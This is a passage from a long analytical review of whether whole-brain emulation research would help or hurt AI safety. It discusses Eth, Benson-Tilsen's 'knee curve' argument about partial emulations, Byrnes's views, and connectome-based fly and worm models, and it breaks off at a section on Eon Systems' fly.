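On the second transition, Eth argued that a team of clever, ethical emulations would have a better chance than living people of building later AI safely, and that if such a team failed, living people would probably have failed too. Eth was less sure about an economy full of emulations. Drawing on economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Eth expected emulated workers to be more patient, more careful and probably better at coordinating than most people today. But employers would select them for profit, and fiercer competition could lead firms to skimp on safety.

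Eth's main proposal concerns nanoscale neural probes, devices not yet invented that would sit inside a living brain and record electrical and chemical activity in many cells at once. Neuromorphic AI and emulation both need neuroscience and computing power, but Eth argued that only emulation is likely to need the probes.

Much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses. A neuron's branches compute, synapses alter the signals they pass on, about two hundred less common chemicals modulate activity, and neurons can influence one another through local electric fields without a synapse between them. No existing tool could record all of this across a large living circuit. Eth was therefore "very doubtful" of the roadmap's plan to combine mass scanning of dead brains with laboratory experiments on neurons.

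Someone building neuromorphic AI could do without most of this detail. General principles might be enough, and an engineer could use another algorithm for the same job where the brain's method remained unknown. So faster progress on probes should help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. Conversely, Eth warned that rapid progress in neuroscience would favor neuromorphic AI if probes lagged behind.

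One objection is that probes would also help neuromorphic AI relative to AI designed from scratch. Eth acknowledged this and replied with an argument about close races, which can be illustrated with invented dates. Suppose that without probes, AI designed from scratch would arrive in 2048, neuromorphic AI in 2050 and emulation in 2053. If probes brought neuromorphic AI forward by four years and emulation by eight, emulation would arrive first, in 2045. If they brought emulation forward by only six years, neuromorphic AI would arrive first, in 2046, and the probes would have caused the outcome Bostrom feared.

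Eth thought the second case less likely, because neuromorphic AI and emulation have so much in common that they should arrive close together, while AI designed from scratch could arrive at any time. The probes do harm only if AI designed from scratch would arrive within a narrow window. If it would arrive in 2035, the probes do not change which kind comes first. If it would arrive in 2070, neuromorphic AI would come first even without the probes, so they can only improve matters.

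This is a good argument about timing, but it depends on the assumption that probes would speed up emulation much more than neuromorphic AI. That doesn't follow from the fact that emulation requires probes, because recordings of large living circuits at work would also be valuable to anyone trying to learn how the cortex computes. By Eth's own account, probes could reveal both the architecture and the function of neural circuits.

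Bostrom's advice to favour scanning is almost the opposite. Scans of dead tissue show structure but little function, so they may help AI developers less. But if Eth is right about what happens inside cells, such scans are also not enough for emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues have more recently raised doubts about recording a whole mammalian brain, which make the probes look even further off than they did in 2017.

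Eth also opposed trying to slow neuroscience down. Far fewer people work on the protective technology than on the risky one, so each extra person working on it should make more difference. Calls to slow research could make scientists dismiss all talk of safety as alarmism, and if the cautious scientists stopped, people who cared less about safety would take over the work.

### The 2019 Carboncopies workshop

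*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop held in March 2019 by the Carboncopies Foundation, an emulation organisation. Randal Koene, who founded Carboncopies, raised a stronger version of Bostrom's worry, that brain research might reveal the crucial insights behind a sudden leap to superintelligent AI that would otherwise never happen.

Koene and Sandberg discussed this and concluded that emulation research would not necessarily produce such insights. One possible reason, given in Wiley's summary and similar to the 2008 roadmap's, is that emulation depends more on reproducing low-level processes than on learning the algorithms behind intelligence. Wiley thought it unclear whether emulation work would play a significant part in AI research.

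"Not necessarily" is a weak reassurance, since Bostrom's argument requires only a good chance of spillover. The distinction between low-level processes and algorithms also fails for the brain's learning rules, which a lasting emulation needs. Researchers might record these rules accurately without knowing why they work, and an AI developer could then copy them without knowing why either, which is the kind of imitation Bostrom thought dangerous.

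Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of organisations concerned with existential risk, doubted that emulation could help people keep up with AI. He noted that little could have been done to keep horses competitive with cars. He also warned that, if emulation succeeded, some highly capable emulations might not be quite human, and that giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some other advantage.

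The forum thread *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* develops a similar idea. Its original poster expects emulations to be easy to alter, so anyone running them for profit would prefer versions with faster connections, sharper focus and no legal claim to personhood. After enough changes, the result would be neuromorphic AI. This is the other kind of coupling in Bostrom's definition, where the dangerous technology is an obvious next step after the desirable one. A head start for emulation would then be worth little unless someone could enforce limits on how owners altered the emulations.

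Ben Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build AGI, called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and preferred engineering. But he was more immediately worried about existing AI, which he thought companies and armies mostly used for selling, spying and killing. An AGI that grew out of such systems might turn out badly too. On that view, AI could be dangerous even if nobody pushes for emulation, which raises A in the break-even formula and makes a push easier to justify.

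### A race that other AI is winning

All these arguments treat the three kinds of AI as serious rivals, a view that AI researchers never generally shared. In a survey described in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence and let people choose several. Among participants at AGI conferences, 46% included whole-brain emulation, but none of the respondents from the hundred most-cited authors in AI did.

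Since then, AI that doesn't copy the brain has moved far ahead. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) found no comprehensive evaluation of emulation since the 2008 roadmap, and gave the acceleration of AI as a reason to reassess it. The institute said shorter AGI timelines had led some people to ask whether a big enough effort could still change which technology arrives first. In its invitation to the *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, it asked which approaches could safely advance "soon enough to matter".

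On present estimates, emulation will probably not arrive soon enough to come before AI. Bostrom noted that a push for emulation changes the order only when the two technologies would otherwise arrive close together, with AI slightly ahead. Schons guesses that a human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s at the earliest, and djbinder expects one only after AGI. This is bad news for anyone hoping for emulation first, but it also weakens the original objection to pursuing it, because neuromorphic AI is now less likely to come first as well.

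Suppose the invented example is changed so that, even with a push, AI designed from scratch still comes first 90% of the time. The remaining 10% splits as before, 15% of it to emulation and 85% to neuromorphic AI. The total risk is then 0.9 × 40% + 0.015 × 20% + 0.085 × 50% = 40.55%, so the push adds about half a percentage point of risk rather than the earlier five and a half.

The safety gap in step 4 has probably narrowed too. Bostrom contrasted designers who understand their system with imitators who do not. But today's leading systems get their abilities from training, and their developers do not fully understand them either. These systems have also learned a good deal about human values from text. A machine built on the cortex's learning rules might still be less safe, for example if it learned more from its own experience and less from what people had written, but the case for that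 has to rest on particulars of the design rather than on the general claim that brain-like AI is messier.

The original worry still mostly applies under the global moratorium that djbinder's estimate assumes. A moratorium would give neuromorphic AI and emulation the same time to catch up, and it would leave emulation laboratories among the few places still producing new knowledge about how intelligence works. A government that wanted emulation first would have to stop others from using the laboratories' results and would need a way to tell a partly finished emulation from neuromorphic AI.

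Without a moratorium, the greater danger may come from developers adding findings about the brain, such as a learning rule, to a system that is already ahead, rather than from a separate, brain-like machine. The order of arrival would stay the same, but the leading system would arrive sooner or be more capable. In the adjusted example, if that raised the risk from AI designed from scratch by one percentage point, the total risk would rise by 0.9 points, more than the whole effect of the change in order.

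## Partial brain emulations and the case against emulation research

Bostrom worried that someone would use brain research to build a rival machine before anyone finished an emulation. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues more broadly that, even if nobody builds such a machine, any project with a real chance of emulating a person will first produce pieces of human intelligence that AI developers can use. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who has also written about the difficulty of aligning AI in *TsviBT's Shortform* (2024), published the essay in 2026, probably in the summer.

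### What counts as a partial emulation

A partial brain emulation is a program, model or method that reproduces some of what makes brains intelligent without reproducing a whole brain. It doesn't have to speak, think or resemble a brain. One of Benson-Tilsen's examples is a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. The term also covers the tools and knowledge that would let someone build one, so a reliable way to measure how synapses change might count even before anyone had used it to write a program.

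Benson-Tilsen defines emulation research as work that helps people reproduce the brain algorithms behind human intelligence on a computer. Part of the conclusion is therefore true by definition. But the definition is fair for anyone who wants a lasting copy of a person, because a copy that couldn't reason and learn as the person did would not be a copy of that person.

The claim is also narrower than the essay's title suggests. Benson-Tilsen thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. He sees the danger in trying to emulate a whole brain, which leads researchers to the experiments that reveal how intelligence works.

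In the comments, Benson-Tilsen was more confident that a successful project must have produced dangerous capabilities at some point than that any particular kind of research is dangerous. This is a reasonable argument about a whole programme, but it gives little help to a funder choosing between a new microscope and a study of synapses. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AGI, mostly agreed with the essay but made this complaint. Byrnes would rather ask what each project makes possible than whether its results count as a partial emulation, and would exempt some brain mapping. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the criticism was fair.

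### Many parts of unequal difficulty

An emulation needs good models of many things, including fast electrical signals, changes in synapses, the slow growth of a neuron's branches and the activity of its genes. Benson-Tilsen expects progress on each to be gradual, with expensive and noisy results at first and cheaper, cleaner ones later. Benson-Tilsen thinks it very unlikely that a scanning project would produce no data for the first 95% of its life, while engineers build the apparatus, and then produce everything at once.

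The parts also differ greatly in difficulty. Some brain regions are easier to reach than others, some cell types are rare, and some processes take milliseconds while others take days. Recording methods that cover more of the brain usually capture less detail. More money would speed up the work, but it would probably leave several of the hardest parts unsolved unless the effort were enormous.

A made-up example shows why partial success is more likely than complete success. If an emulation requires ten independent achievements and a project has an 80% chance of each, it will manage eight on average. Its chance of managing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, while its chance of managing at least five is over 99%.

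In practice, the achievements would not be independent of each other. A large advance in automated research might produce many of them at once and leave outsiders little time to use the partial results. But if AI made that advance possible, AI would already be very capable, and brain research would have less to add.

The risk from partial brain emulations depends more on the order in which researchers work out the brain's parts than on how many they work out. Early emulations would be fairly harmless if the parts that make people intelligent came last, but Byrnes's account of the brain gives a reason to expect those parts early. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), Byrnes attributes human intelligence to a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, so someone who worked out that algorithm in one patch of cortex might have most of it. Byrnes thinks human drives depend on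 a few thousand small groups of neurons with different jobs, which researchers would have to work out piece by piece. If this is right, researchers would probably reproduce the ability to learn in a computer before human kindness.

### Whether AI developers could use the results

Benson-Tilsen argues that a partial emulation with no power cannot be very close to a human mind, and that AI developers will probably adopt one that is powerful. These developers have the software and experience to apply new ideas, and finding such applications is their job.

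The essay compares this with the history of AI safety research. According to Benson-Tilsen, neither the researchers who avoided the question of how AGI would work nor those who engaged with it in public learned how to align AGI, and the second group sped up AI capabilities. This is one person's reading of a disputed history. Benson-Tilsen has the impression that AI has so far taken little from neuroscience, but attributes this to how little neuroscientists have achieved, and does not base the argument on past borrowing.

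One commenter doubted that a neuron-level copy would teach anyone how intelligence works, pointing out that engineers can already read every number inside a language model and still have no theory of intelligence. Benson-Tilsen answers that developers would not need a theory, because they could use the copied piece as a component, train the whole system and keep whatever worked.

Byrnes doubts that anyone could run a copy they did not understand, because simulating every small part of a system wastes so much computation. Byrnes gives the example of the 1972 video game *Pong*, which would be too slow to play in real time on even the fastest modern computer if it were simulated transistor by transistor. This makes crude early copies somewhat less worrying. But the people building the emulation would face the same problem, and would have to find the logic of the algorithm to make their program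 fast enough to be practical. AI developers could then use that logic too.

The commenter also argued that AI companies are having "zero problems" making AI more capable, so either governments will ban AI research or the companies will reach superintelligence without brain data. Benson-Tilsen replied that this argument also undermines the case for emulation. The plan is for an emulated person to become intelligent enough to stop dangerous AI, which assumes that the human brain has some important ability that AI companies have not yet matched. If it does, the project must put that ability on a computer before it can finish.

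This is a good reply to the commenter, who thinks the human brain has a decisive advantage over current AI. It works less well against people who want an emulation because they trust it. A copied person could be a valuable overseer even if it had no ability that AI companies lack, at least if it could keep up with the systems it oversaw.

If djbinder is right that emulations will never compete with purpose-built AI, AI developers would have less to take from them. But an emulation might be uncompetitive only because it reproduces so much biology, and one of its parts, such as a learning rule, could still be valuable. Another commenter, who is interested in emulation as a way to revive preserved brains, expected it to do little for AI capabilities and probably not much for alignment, partly because other AI is advancing quickly.

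### The curve of harm and benefit

The hoped-for safety benefit comes only near the end of the work, because an emulation needs human values as well as human abilities. Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers are far more likely to get stuck with something capable but not fully human than to go straight from a useless program to a person. The essay's rough estimate is that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be quite bad, while solving nearly all of it would be great.

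Benson-Tilsen calls the result a "knee curve". Plotted against progress, the benefit to humanity starts at zero, falls below zero for most of the way, and rises sharply near the end. One commenter would draw the end of the curve lower as well, because enhanced emulations would have power over everyone else.

Emulation research can be a good bet even if the curve is below zero for most of its length. Suppose, for illustration, that partial results would raise the risk of an AI disaster by 3 percentage points and a finished emulation would lower it by 30. With an 11% chance of finishing, the expected reduction would be 0.11 × 30 = 3.3 points, slightly more than the increase from partial results. With a 5% chance, it would be only 1.5 points, half the increase. Whether the research is "net harmful by default" therefore depends on the chance of finishing and how much a finished emulation would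 reduce the risk, as well as on the shape of the curve.

Benson-Tilsen's case is strongest on the chance of completing an emulation. The essay describes a human emulation as by far the most complex structure people would ever have made, and most projects that difficult would stop partway. A small donor faces even worse odds, since a modest grant is much more likely to pay for another partial result than for the last piece of a complete emulation.

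### Filling the gaps with machine learning

In the rest of the case, Benson-Tilsen answers people who think a project could reach a whole emulation without releasing dangerous parts. Some hope that machine learning could supply whatever neuroscientists cannot measure. Modellers would build the parts they understood, leave adjustable numbers in the rest, and train the program until it behaved correctly as a whole.

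Something like this may be unavoidable in large brains, because physical limits on recording will leave gaps in the data. Benson-Tilsen points out that researchers already fit fly models this way. In 2024, Cowley and colleagues used the fly's overall behaviour to set the parameters of one model, and Lappalainen and colleagues used performance on a task to set those of another.

Benson-Tilsen objects that a part that works is much easier to find than the part a human brain uses, because usefulness is easy to measure and reward, while being human in the right way is not. Each substitute could therefore make the program more capable without making it much more human. The project would also have shown AI developers how to take a partly copied brain and train it until it performs better, and they would have no reason to care whether the result still resembled a person.

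Zanichelli and colleagues put more weight on a stricter method. Researchers would study small animals to learn how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, then use what they learn to infer how neurons behave in larger brains. They cite a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, which found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength.

This stays closer to the biology than training does, so it does less to weaken the argument that the copy would have human values. Benson-Tilsen replies that synapse strength is only one electrical property. The changes a neuron undergoes over minutes, hours and days would be harder to infer, and a lasting emulation also needs to reproduce them.

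### Modelling the brain more coarsely

A related hope is that much of the biology doesn't matter. Brains consist of cells because they evolved in animals made of cells, and a program might capture the same information processing without most of the chemistry. Benson-Tilsen accepts part of this, agreeing that nobody needs to simulate every protein and fat molecule.

But some small details, such as the shape of a neuron's membrane, the proteins on its surface and the genes it has switched on, can change how it computes. To leave such a detail out safely, a modeller has to know what it contributes, and finding out requires the slow laboratory work that the coarser model was supposed to avoid. The modeller could instead train a substitute, with the drawbacks already described, or work out what the detail does in the brain's algorithm, which an AI developer would also want to know.

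Emulation would take much less work if researchers could model a single neuron extremely well, or a microcolumn (a narrow vertical group of neurons in the cortex), and copy that model across the brain. Benson-Tilsen regards such general-purpose components as dangerous partial emulations in their own right. A component that works almost anywhere in the cortex would be far easier to reuse in an AI system than a messy model of one particular brain.

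### Copying without understanding

A more radical plan would avoid extracting any principles. In the extreme case, researchers would use a hypothetical scanner to record every atom in a brain, then simulate them all. If the simulation failed, they would close the project and publish nothing. This takes the idea behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap to its limit.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the plan is coherent but impossible to follow in practice. A team would have to test its methods on small pieces of brain, build rough models of neurons and assemble incomplete data. Once people can copy a whole brain, they can also copy a small piece of cortex. Their techniques would spread when staff changed jobs, and the mere news that something had worked would encourage other groups to try it.

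Byrnes criticised the same hope earlier, in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), and associated it with davidad and Robin Hanson. Byrnes describes spending whole days on questions such as why certain neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for the hormone oxytocin. A perfect copy would include the receptors even if nobody knew why they were there. But every feasible model leaves things out, and someone who doesn't know what the receptors do can't tell whether they are safe to omit.

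### Leaving out learning

A project could also model the brain's fast electrical activity but leave out the slower changes by which the brain learns. If the dangerous algorithms lie in those slower changes, AI developers would find little in the model that they could use.

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a computer model of 139,255 fly neurons controlling a simulated body, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The body walked, turned and groomed its antennae, but the model cannot form a memory because it has no rules for changing its synapses.

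Benson-Tilsen thinks a human version would avoid the danger by giving up most of the benefit, because it would be another short-lived copy that couldn't form new concepts or work through a long problem.

That is a convincing answer to people who want an emulation to do alignment research, but it doesn't apply to people with more modest aims. Dueweke (2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, that researchers can use to study how damage from Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spreads. Some of that work may not need a model that can learn.

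### Keeping the project secret

The remaining option is to do the dangerous work in secret. A single well-funded organisation would develop a human emulation and release nothing until it was complete. If nothing leaked, the partial results could do no harm.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that a project of this size could stay secret for so many years. More than 150 scientists worked on the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and a human brain is more than a million times larger. Automation would cut the labour per cubic millimetre, but emulating a human brain would still take many people. Schons counts only a few hundred researchers working on brain emulation worldwide, spread across academic laboratories. A secret project would have to recruit a large share of them from a field where careers depend on publishing, and stop them from discussing their work.

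Secrecy would also slow the science, because outsiders could not check the results or contribute better methods. Secrecy might still work for a short final stage if most of the necessary knowledge were already public, but AI developers would then have that knowledge too.

### A mouse cortex at human size

The commenter who thought AI companies need no help also thought the sensible course was to start with small brains, first those of fruit flies, then those of mice and perhaps small primates. Davy Deng, a doctoral student working on emulation at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the most promising path begins with the nervous system of a small worm.

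Small animals make good tests. The commenter noted that people of ordinary ability could check whether an emulated mouse behaved like a mouse, while nobody has an equally clear test of whether an advanced AI is aligned. The commenter also thought a mouse emulation would never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran.

Benson-Tilsen did not dispute that. The fear is that while the original team was working towards a human brain, someone else would take the mouse's cortex, make it far larger and train it as an AI system.

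A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse brain, which has about 70 million. This ratio is only a rough guide to the cortex, because many of those neurons are elsewhere, especially in the cerebellum. The mouse cortex simulation that Dueweke describes has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The usual estimate for the human cortex is about 16 billion neurons, so matching it would require enlarging the simulation about 1,600 times. With the same number of synapses per neuron, the enlarged simulation would have about 42 trillion synapses.

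The cost would not deter a large AI company. At about 20 bytes of memory per synapse, the figure in djbinder's memo, the enlarged cortex would need roughly 10,700 H100 processors. At $2 an hour each, running them for a year would cost just under $190 million, plus the cost of the extra computing needed for learning. In that year, the program would gain one to five years of experience if it ran at one to five times natural speed.

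Getting a capable system would be harder than paying for it, and would depend on several things:

- **The model would have to learn.** Copying and enlarging a fixed set of synapses would produce a bigger record of what one mouse knew.
- **The same algorithm would have to work at a larger size.** Byrnes's theory makes this plausible, but evolution may have changed the algorithm as well as the size of the cortex between mice and humans. Benson-Tilsen allows that human cortex might contain something new.
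- **Someone would have to connect the larger cortex.** Without links between them, 1,600 copies would behave like 1,600 separate mice. There are about 1.3 million possible pairs of copies, and a mouse connectome does not show which to link or how. Training might find a good arrangement, but nobody has shown that it would.
- **The system would need something to learn from and a reason to learn it.** In an animal, other parts of the brain tell the cortex which outcomes matter. Developers would have to supply those signals themselves, along with suitable data.
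- **The result would have to add something to existing AI.** An enlarged mouse that merely matched a language model at greater cost would make little difference.

These are demanding conditions, and I would not expect anyone to satisfy them by literally multiplying a mouse.

A developer who learned the rule by which the mouse cortex changes its synapses would more likely put it into an ordinary neural network, which engineers already know how to enlarge and train. The wiring problem would then mostly disappear. The rule would still have to scale and add something new, so those two conditions matter most.

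Benson-Tilsen also argues that a failure with the mouse would not settle the question, because the emulation project would next copy a small primate and later perhaps a chimpanzee. Benson-Tilsen finds it hard to believe that nobody could enlarge and train any of these brains to superhuman level before the first human emulation was ready. The commenter replied that an enlarged chimpanzee would probably be better aligned than a scaled-up language model. But an AI developer would not have to preserve the chimpanzee's character and could use its cortex as part of a very different system.

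The commenter's argument about money is stronger. A mouse emulation might bring in no immediate revenue, and the commenter put the chance of emulation keeping up with AI companies in a free market at under 5%. Companies that can improve their products in other ways may not bother to scale up a mouse emulation. Still, some investors are willing to pay for brain research, and the company Flourish already has a large budget for finding the brain's "core algorithm".

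Starting with small brains may even help such companies. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, emulating a brain with under a million neurons would help show which structures are essential and which are optional. Modellers need to know this before they try to emulate a mouse brain. AI developers would also learn which parts of the brain are worth copying, even though the emulated animal itself would be harmless.

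### How Benson-Tilsen thinks the argument could fail

Benson-Tilsen states the case strongly to encourage debate, but describes these opinions as mostly recent. Benson-Tilsen also acknowledges being far from an expert in neuroscience and not having tried hard to find an emulation plan that would survive the criticism.

The essay lists several ways its conclusion could be wrong. Even if the rest of the argument were correct, a crash project would make sense under some combinations of beliefs about AI and emulation, such as that disaster is nearly certain without an emulation and that a fast project could succeed. A model of the brain's electrical structure alone might be useful and fairly easy to build. Brain mapping that makes no attempt to work out the learning algorithm might do more good than harm, which Benson-Tilsen believes "a little bit". AI developers might also find partial emulations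 much harder to use than the essay assumes.

The last of these seems the most likely. Today's AI companies have built their software, processors and training methods around systems very unlike brains. A biological learning rule might need years of adaptation before it improved these systems, if it ever did. The history of AI offers some evidence about this, but Benson-Tilsen would discount it, arguing that neuroscientists have not yet discovered much that AI researchers could use.

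The essay's other exception covers the case where another group has already discovered the dangerous algorithms but not yet turned them into dangerous AI. An emulation project would then add little to the danger, and racing to finish it could make sense. But Benson-Tilsen does not think a rival's attempt alone justifies joining in, because a talented new team might discover something the rival would have missed. The exception applies only if the rival has already found the algorithms, and a company that had found the brain's learning algorithm might well keep it secret.

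## What a wiring diagram reveals about how the brain learns

Benson-Tilsen argues against emulation research but allows for brain mapping that doesn't try to work out the learning algorithm. The idea comes from Byrnes, who argued in 2023 that better maps would only slightly improve our understanding of how the cortex learns. In machine-learning terms, Byrnes wrote, a map of the cortex mainly records the parameters of a trained model and gives only indirect information about the algorithm that set them.

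AI developers already have language models that are very good at applying existing knowledge, so Byrnes thinks the dangerous discovery would be how an animal works out something new. A snapshot of one animal's cortex might in principle show what that animal knew, but this would be of little use to someone trying to build an AI that learns better.

### A network with one weight

A small example shows how a finished network can hide the method that produced it. Suppose a network has a single weight, which starts at 0, and its output is that weight times its input. To teach it y = 2x, a teacher repeatedly shows it the input 1 with the correct answer, 2.

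Several learning rules would work. One halves the remaining error at each step. Another raises the weight by 0.5 when the output is too low and lowers it by 0.5 when the output is too high. A third changes the weight at random and keeps only the changes that reduce the error.

| Step | Halve the error | Fixed steps of 0.5 | Trial and error (one possible run) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
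| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Eventually | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who measured the final weight could copy it to make a network that doubles numbers. But the weight alone would not show which learning rule had set it, and it would not help them build a network that could learn to triple numbers.

### What several maps could add

The example favours Byrnes, because it allows only one correct weight and only one look at it. Measuring the weight at several points during training would distinguish the rules, because the changes shrink under the halving rule but stay the same size under the fixed-step rule. Scanning destroys a brain, so researchers would have to map different animals at different ages. Maps of several animals with the same experience would also help. After two steps, every animal using the halving rule would have a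 weight of 1.5, while animals that learned by trial and error would differ from one another.

Real brains also have many ways to get the same result, and the one an animal ends up with may give evidence of its learning rule. Suppose a network adds up two inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, and both inputs are always 1. It gives the answer 2 if the weights are 1 and 1, but also if they are 2 and 0. A rule that corrects both weights equally, starting from zero, will end at 1 and 1. A rule that strengthens only the larger weight will end at about 2 and 0. The result also depends on the starting point. If the weights start at 1 and 0, the equal-correction rule ends at 1.5 and 0.5. Inferring the rule from an adult brain would therefore require knowing how the young brain was wired.

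Besides showing which neurons connect, a wiring diagram that includes synapse sizes gives a rough measure of the weights. Molecular labels could add more. For example, if a synapse has receptors for dopamine, a chemical that carries reward signals, reward probably affects how that synapse changes. Labelling enough different molecules is hard. One proposal in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is to wash one set of fluorescent tags out of the tissue and add another, many times over, if the sample can survive it.

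Another reason Byrnes expects little danger from a large map is that neuroscientists already have much of the relevant data. Small studies have examined the recurring circuits of the cortex in detail, atlases record gene activity in each type of cell in the mouse cortex, and the MICrONS programme has mapped a cubic millimetre of that cortex. Byrnes doubts that a whole-brain map would include any data about a small patch of cortex that smaller studies had not already collected. Benson-Tilsen is less sure that this holds for human cortex.

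Byrnes's argument is convincing for a map of one adult mouse's brain. But cheap mapping would allow comparisons that were too expensive before, such as the same patch of cortex in a hundred mice of different ages or with different training. Such a comparison would produce less data than a whole-brain map but would be much more directly relevant to the learning algorithm.

### What researchers have inferred since 2024

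Some researchers have started to look for traces of learning in brain maps. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* compared the wiring of mouse neurons with recordings of what those neurons responded to. Neurons that preferred similar visual features had more and larger synapses between them, but responding to nearby parts of the visual field made no such difference. The paper takes this as a sign of Hebbian learning, in which a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together.

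The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed this kind of rule in 1949, so the finding mainly supports an old idea. Hebbian rules also differ in important ways, such as what stops synapses from growing forever and whether reward matters. The causation could also run the other way, since two neurons may come to prefer the same features because they are connected.

The problem is clearer in the insect compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way the insect is facing. *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* worked out how strongly the neurons in such a ring should connect. The wiring of the locust and the fruit fly fits the theory, and a simple Hebbian rule can produce that wiring. But the paper also cites earlier work in which a rule based on prediction produced a compass circuit, so the existence of the circuit does not show which rule built it.

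Engineering methods can also produce brain-like structures. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) describes a model in which synapses can move between a neuron's branches during training. The researchers wanted to know whether optimising for a task, by any method, would produce arrangements like those in the brain. They used backpropagation, the standard method in AI, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, but they did not suggest that neurons do the same. If such different methods lead to similar arrangements, finding one in a real brain is only weak evidence of which method produced it. According to the paper, no technology can yet show experimentally how the placement of synapses changes during learning.

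Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, looked for learning rules in a different kind of data, recordings of neural activity or behaviour over the whole course of learning. They wrote a rule as a formula that has adjustable numbers and can depend on the neurons' activity and the synapse's current strength. A program simulates learning under that formula and adjusts the numbers until the simulated activity or behaviour matches the recording. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered several known rules, including Oja's rule, a version of Hebbian learning that keeps synapses from growing without limit.

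This method needs a record of change over time, which a single map does not contain. Even that record may not be enough, judging by the title of a study cited in the 2024 review *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*: "Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules".

Maps reveal more about what a circuit does than about how it learned to do it. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from wiring that six cell types in the fly's visual system detect the orientation of what the fly sees. None of the studies above discovered a learning rule from a map alone. This supports Byrnes, though few people have tried, and nobody has had the series of maps that would give them the best chance.

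### Simulations built on maps

Computer models test what a map contains, because a program has to use the wiring to run. Most of these models need information from other sources even to behave correctly, and none has learned by a rule taken from the map.

| Model | What came from the map | What came from training or from people | Can it learn? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly vision (2024) | Connections among 64 types of cell | 734 numbers, set by training on video | No, the numbers stay fixed after training |
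| Eon Systems' embodied fly (March 2026) | Wiring of about 140,000 brain neurons | Movements from trained controllers, and links between brain and body chosen by hand | No |
| Worm brain in a fly body (2026) | The worm's wiring | A trained network that turns the worm's signals into leg movements | Only through the engineers' training |
| Fly leg circuits (September 2026) | Wiring of about 10,000 neurons | Three overall settings, chosen by search | No |
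| Fly brain and nerve cord (October 2026) | Wiring of 172,433 neurons | Cell properties from an earlier model, and two rules linking brain and body | Yes, after researchers add a rule known from experiments |

**Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks** helps explain why a map is often insufficient. The researchers trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a simulated "teacher" network with the same connections, but the properties of the student's neurons and synapses were unknown. Many different settings of those properties could perform the same task, so the student's neurons might not behave like the teacher's. According to the abstract of a talk on this theory, listed by the seminar site World Wide (2024), recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity.

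#### The worm

Researchers have had a map of the 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody can yet reproduce all of the worm's behaviour by modelling its neurons from the bottom up. Measurements also show that signals spread through its nervous system differently from predictions based on its anatomy.

Modellers have made progress by adding other data. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* mentions whole-brain models of the worm that take their structure from anatomy and fit the rest to recorded activity. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) notes that other models connect a simulated worm brain to a body and an environment. Fitting a model to recorded activity can set the strength of its connections, but does not by itself show how the worm changes those strengths.

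The worm may be unusually hard to emulate. A commenter on the blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that each neuron in a tiny brain has a specialised job, so a modeller has to get every one right, whereas neurons in larger brains are more interchangeable. Byrnes warned a commenter against concluding from the worm that human emulation must be far off, because someone who had worked on emulating the worm was more optimistic.

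#### Fly vision

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) is the best example of training a model around a map. It describes a model of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections from the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The map supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each, but not how quickly the neurons respond, their resting voltages or the strength of a single synapse.

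The team assumed that neurons of the same type share these properties. This left only 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million if the connections had been unknown too. They then used backpropagation to train the model to detect motion in video, without giving it any recordings of fly neurons. They trained it fifty times, got a different set of numbers each time, and concentrated on the ten versions that did the task best.

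The models' predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some of the fly's visual cells respond more to light getting brighter and others to it getting darker. The median prediction was correct for all 32 cell types whose response was already known from experiments. The models also correctly predicted which cells detect the direction of motion.

Both the map and the training were necessary. When the model had the full map but random values for the unknown parameters, it still predicted which cells respond more to brightening or to darkening, but did badly on the direction of motion. It predicted neural activity poorly when it was trained with only a rough map of which cell types connect.

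This is strong evidence that training can recover missing details of a circuit when the map is good and the circuit's task is known. It provides little evidence about how the fly learns, because the model was trained with backpropagation, an engineering algorithm, and has no rule for changing itself after training.

#### Eon Systems' fly

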